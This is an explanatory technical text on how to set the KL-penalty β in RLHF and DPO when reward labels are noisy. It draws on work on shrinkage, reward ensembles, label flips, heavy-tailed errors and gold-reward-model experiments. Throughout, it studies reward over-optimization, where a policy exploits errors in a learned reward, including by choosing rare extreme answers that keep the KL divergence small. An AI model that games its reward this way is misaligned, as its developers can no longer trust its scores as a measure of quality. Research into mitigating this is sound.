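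This is the simplest form of Tikhonov's method. When every singular value is 1, its squared penalty divides each estimate by 1 + α, so α = s/v gives the same shrinkage. But Tikhonov's method shrinks patterns with small singular values more than the rest, whereas β shrinks everything by the same factor.

The formula also requires the β that would be right if the rewards were perfect. A positive value makes sense if staying near the reference policy is useful in itself, for example because it keeps the answers varied. But if the penalty exists only to guard against errors in the reward, the right β for perfect rewards is zero, and multiplying it by 1.5 still gives zero. In this model the average true reward keeps rising as β falls, however noisy the scores are.

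Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same shrinkage factor and also conclude that if this were the only problem, a higher score would always mean a higher expected true reward. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so the errors must have been of another kind.

### When some scores are noisier than others

A single β is enough only if the errors are equally large for all answers. Suppose that answers A and B both score 2, the average reward is 0 and v is 1. If the error variance is 0.5 for A and 3 for B, the best estimates of their rewards are 1.33 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to B's should then be 5.3 times what it is under the reference policy. Training on the raw scores leaves that ratio unchanged at every β.

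Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a penalty for each answer. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over the answer's possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may shift that distribution toward low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The reward that survives the adversary's best choice is

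−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

If the distribution is Gaussian, this is exactly

mean − variance/(2β).

The formula connects three older rules for combining an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. It approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β goes to zero. The Gaussian version subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance, as the third rule does, but the multiple is fixed at 1/(2β) instead of tuned.

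The Gaussian version can be far too pessimistic when β is small. Take ten reward models, of which eight give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1:

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the Gaussian version falls well below the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

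If every answer has the same variance, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every reward, so the policy doesn't change. But the shrinkage formula raises β in that case. The penalty and the formula are compatible if the mean in the penalty is already a best estimate, but an ensemble's average score usually isn't one. Ten models trained on the same noisy labels can all give an answer the same inflated score.

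Uncertainty by itself does not require a penalty. A developer who wants the highest expected reward should use the best estimates and subtract nothing. Another derivation in the same paper treats e^(r/β) as a probability of success and averages it over the possible rewards, which adds variance/(2β) instead of subtracting it. The minus sign comes from a decision to guard against the worst case. Hahami and colleagues also use the same β in the adversary's cost and the policy objective for simplicity, but the two values can differ. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

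### Scores that noise has already shrunk

The shrinkage formula assumes that the scores are right on average. Label flips break this assumption because they shrink the fitted reward differences. Flipping 20% of labels, for example, shrinks a difference of 2.20 to 1.05. A policy trained on the shrunken difference with β = 0.10 moves as far from the reference policy as one trained on the true difference with β = 0.21. Raising β to account for the flips would therefore correct for the same noise twice.

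Both effects fit into one formula if flips shrink all differences by roughly the same factor k. The score is then k times the true reward plus an error of variance s, and the best β is the original one multiplied by

k + s/(kv).

The first term lowers β to undo the shrinkage, while the second raises it to allow for random error. If flips halve the rewards and there is no random error, β should be halved. If the error variance is instead a quarter of v, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and β should stay the same. In practice, flips shrink large differences more than small ones, so no single k is exact.

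Regularizing the reward model also shrinks its rewards, so with a well-chosen α they are already close to the best estimates and β needs no further increase. The case for raising β is strongest when the reward model has fitted its labels too closely. Even then, a larger β only partly fixes the problem, because it can't correct a reward difference that has the wrong sign or is infinite.

### What β does in DPO

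DPO has no separate reward, so β enters the loss on the labels directly. For a pair of answers, the loss is −ln σ(βh), where h is how much training has changed the log-odds of the preferred answer relative to the reference policy. If the policy is unrestricted, βh can take any value, so training settles on the same βh for every β.

Suppose annotators chose A in two of three comparisons. The best-fitting βh is ln 2, which implies a 67% chance of choosing A at any β. With β = 0.5, h is 1.39 and the odds of answer A rise fourfold. With β = 0.1, h is 6.93 and the odds rise about a thousandfold. A smaller β therefore moves the policy further to express the same fitted preference, whose strength depends only on the labels.

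A real policy shares parameters between pairs, and developers stop training early, so β can also affect the fit. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger β scales up the gradient of the DPO loss. With one free parameter per pair and plain gradient descent, each early step changes h in proportion to β, and βh in proportion to β². Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes the fit advance 25 times as fast at first. Adaptive optimizers, which rescale the gradient, reduce this to about five times. After the same number of steps, a DPO policy with a stronger pull toward the reference may therefore have fitted more of the noise.

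This may help to explain why two methods that adjust β during DPO training do so in opposite ways. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, using the original dataset for "low-gap" pairs, in which the two answers are fairly close in quality. To make "high-gap" pairs, they replaced each rejected answer with the output of a small fine-tuned language model. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. With low-gap training pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%, but a larger β helped with high-gap pairs. Their method therefore raises β for batches in which the implicit rewards of the two answers are far apart.

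Labels on close pairs are presumably noisier, so this result is some evidence against using a larger β when labels are noisier. But the experiment did not flip any labels to vary noise directly, and the two datasets differ in more than noise. Every rejected answer in the high-gap pairs comes from the same small model, so a policy could fit those labels by learning to avoid that model's style.

Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, sets β separately for each pair. It estimates the policy at a slightly higher and a slightly lower β by combining the current policy's outputs with the reference policy's. It lowers β for a pair if the lower value would separate the two answers better, and raises it if the higher value would. In practice, it raises β mostly on pairs that the policy has difficulty separating, where β-DPO would lower it.

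With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. The β-DPO figure comes from that method's own report. The gains show that one fixed β is not ideal for these data, but neither study varied the share of wrong labels, so the results don't show whether β should rise or fall as labels get noisier.

### Errors that no KL penalty can contain

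The shrinkage formula also depends on the errors being Gaussian, and Gaussian errors are rarely extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

A policy can gain a lot of reward by choosing extreme answers, yet choose them rarely enough to keep the KL divergence small. Suppose the reference policy produces an answer with a score above t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. A new policy gives such answers a total probability of 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Scores above t average 2t, so this adds about 20 to the average score. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats if t is 1,000, and about 0.00015 if t is a million. As t grows, the extra score stays about the same while the penalty shrinks toward zero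 for any fixed β. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 20 nats at either value of t.

The closed form also fails, because with the heavy tail the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every positive β. If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy can score extremely high and still be no better than the reference policy.

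Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β toward zero makes the true reward grow without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, one on random text and one on both random text and answers from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests and were ambiguous for one model on random text. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats from the reference policy and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

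Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but not this dependence.

### Experiments with a known true reward

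Researchers usually study reward over-optimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They treat its scores as the true reward, train a smaller reward model on its preferences, and use the smaller model to train the policy. They can then see when the two models' scores diverge.

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. They also varied the KL penalty for one pairing of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with every penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping, making the policy settle earlier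 on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to other training settings. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold reward, so they contained no random noise, and the experiment couldn't show how β should change with label noise.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added that noise by flipping 25% of the labels. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters and used them to train a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, with several values of β. For each method they then picked the β that gave the highest final gold reward:

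| Reward used in training | Best β, no flips | Best β, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble mean minus a variance penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This experiment is the closest to a direct test of the question, and the best β rose in only one row. The grid of β values was coarse, so the experiment could have missed a change as small as the shrinkage formula suggests, such as from 0.010 to 0.015. The two effects of label flips may also have partly cancelled each other.

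The β that prevents decline can differ from the one that gives the highest reward. With a single reward model and flipped labels, a β of 0.2 was needed to stop the gold reward from falling late in training, and the final reward was then noticeably lower. With the minimum or the variance penalty, 0.01 was enough. Policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single reward models in 60% of comparisons without flips and 63% with them. These gains held up when the researchers flipped 35% of the labels, but they used only a β of 0.01 in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the best β had changed.

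Flipping labels also increased the variance between the reward models' scores. When the policy trained on the mean score, this variance grew about 2.5-fold from its higher starting level, but with a variance penalty it grew only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean alone had evidently been moving toward answers that some of the models scored too high. But the five models were trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, so if a flipped label causes the same error in all of them, the variance won't reveal it.

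Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, studied noise in the reference policy as well as in the labels. In the reference-policy experiments, they put poor examples into the supervised training data, using bad film reviews in one experiment and rejected HH-RLHF answers in another, and left the preference labels unchanged. The best β for DPO fell as the share of poor examples rose. When all the film reviews were poor, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1. This makes sense because there is less reason to stay close to a bad reference policy.

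The same study then flipped labels while leaving the reference policy intact. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the policy moved away from the reference more slowly during one epoch of training at β = 0.1, as expected if flips shrink the fitted preferences. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore the performance achieved with clean labels. If the reference policy was trained on poor examples, that is therefore a reason to lower β, but wrong preference labels have no such simple remedy.

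More recent work suggests that the choice of reference may matter more than the exact value of β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The best policy after each round is that round's reference times e^(r/β), so i rounds lead to the same optimum as a single round with β/i.

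In practice they did more than that. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge, and measured how often each summary beat a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β tested matched the resets. The paper attributes the gain to long training between resets, which leads the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate in those regions. A more direct method penalizes the size of the policy's gradient and drops the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this method raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and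 44.2% with neither penalty.

The direct method's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak, although that comparison covered only three reward models. If that pattern holds, a noisy reward is a reason to change the kind of regularization and not just to raise β. The experiments didn't vary label noise, and the supporting theory assumes a Gaussian policy, and a language model isn't one. Another ablation, in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), tested three values of β and found that the middle one, 0.03, worked best, but it didn't vary label noise either.

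### Fixing the distance instead of β

Developers can also set a target for the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. A KL-target controller then raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Kwa and colleagues describe this as common practice.

The method resembles Ivanov's, which bounds the size of the solution and needs no noise level. In both, the developer picks a distance and the regularization parameter adjusts to it. But Ivanov's bound is only an upper limit, whereas a controller with a target distance will lower β to move the policy farther from the reference if it is too close. The target is also hard to choose, because few developers would know in advance how many nats separate the reference policy from the best one.

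A fixed target does have one clear advantage, which is that the scale of the rewards no longer matters. If the scores are Gaussian under the reference policy, the KL divergence of the best policy is their variance divided by 2β². If flips halve every reward, the variance falls to a quarter, the controller halves β, and the policy is the same as before. Random error raises the variance, so the controller also raises β, but only by the square root of the factor in the shrinkage formula. Starting from β = 0.10:

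| Change in the scores | Best β | β under a fixed KL target |
|---|---|---|
| Random error with s = v/2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| All rewards halved | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All rewards halved, random error with s = v/4 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In every row, the developer gets the best β by multiplying the KL target by the share of the scores' variance that comes from true rewards. That share is two thirds in the first row, all of it in the second and half in the third. So in this model, noisier labels may raise or lower the best β, but random error always shortens the best distance from the reference policy. With heavy-tailed errors, a short distance offers no protection either.

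### Nothing to compare with the noise level

Ideally, a discrepancy rule would also set the KL target, but policy training has no labels from which to compute a residual. The learned reward and the KL divergence can both be measured, but they usually keep growing as β falls, so neither shows where the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

DPO does have labels, so it has a residual, but an unrestricted policy trained to convergence has the same residual at every β. A developer could therefore use a discrepancy rule to decide when to stop DPO training, but not to choose β.

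The missing information has to come from outside. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements of the true reward on a sample of answers, made for example with a stronger and more expensive judge. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, tunes methods that draw several answers and choose among them by score. In best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, a larger n acts like a smaller β. HedgeTune converts scores to percentiles, estimates the average true reward at each percentile, and solves for the n at which the true reward stops rising.

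For instance, suppose an answer whose learned score is at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true reward of u − u¹⁰/2, so the very highest scores are misleading. If we pick the highest-scoring of n random answers, the average true reward is 0.45 at n = 1, peaks at 0.67 at n = 6, and then falls back toward 0.5 as n grows, while the average learned score keeps rising.

By the same reasoning, lowering β raises the average true reward as long as the true and learned rewards are positively correlated among the current policy's answers. The average true reward peaks when that correlation reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues prove this for a soft version of best-of-n, which chooses higher-scoring answers with higher probability. They tested their method on reward models trained with no flipped labels and with 25% flipped. In some runs the learned reward was misleading from the start, so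 the best choice was to keep the reference policy unchanged.

The Gaussian model has something close to a discrepancy rule. The ideal policy, trained on the true rewards, would raise the average learned score by v/β. A policy that raises it further is exploiting errors in the learned rewards, much as a fit with too small a residual is reproducing noise. Stopping at v/β gives exactly the β of the shrinkage formula. But applying this rule requires knowing s, the variance of the reward errors, from which v follows by subtraction, and s can't be determined from the labels' noise floor alone. For the same noise floor, s could be small if the reward model was trained on a million pairs and large if it was trained on a thousand.

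A developer could estimate how much of the variance in a reward model's scores reflects true reward by training two reward models on separate halves of the labels and comparing their scores for several answers to each prompt. If the two models' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores estimates this share. A correlation of two thirds would mean cutting the KL target by a third. Because each model is trained on only half the labels, the estimate is too low for the final reward model. A bias that all annotators share raises the estimate, because it makes the two models' scores agree more without making them more accurate. If the answers come from the reference policy, the correlation may not reflect errors on the answers that the trained policy will later prefer.
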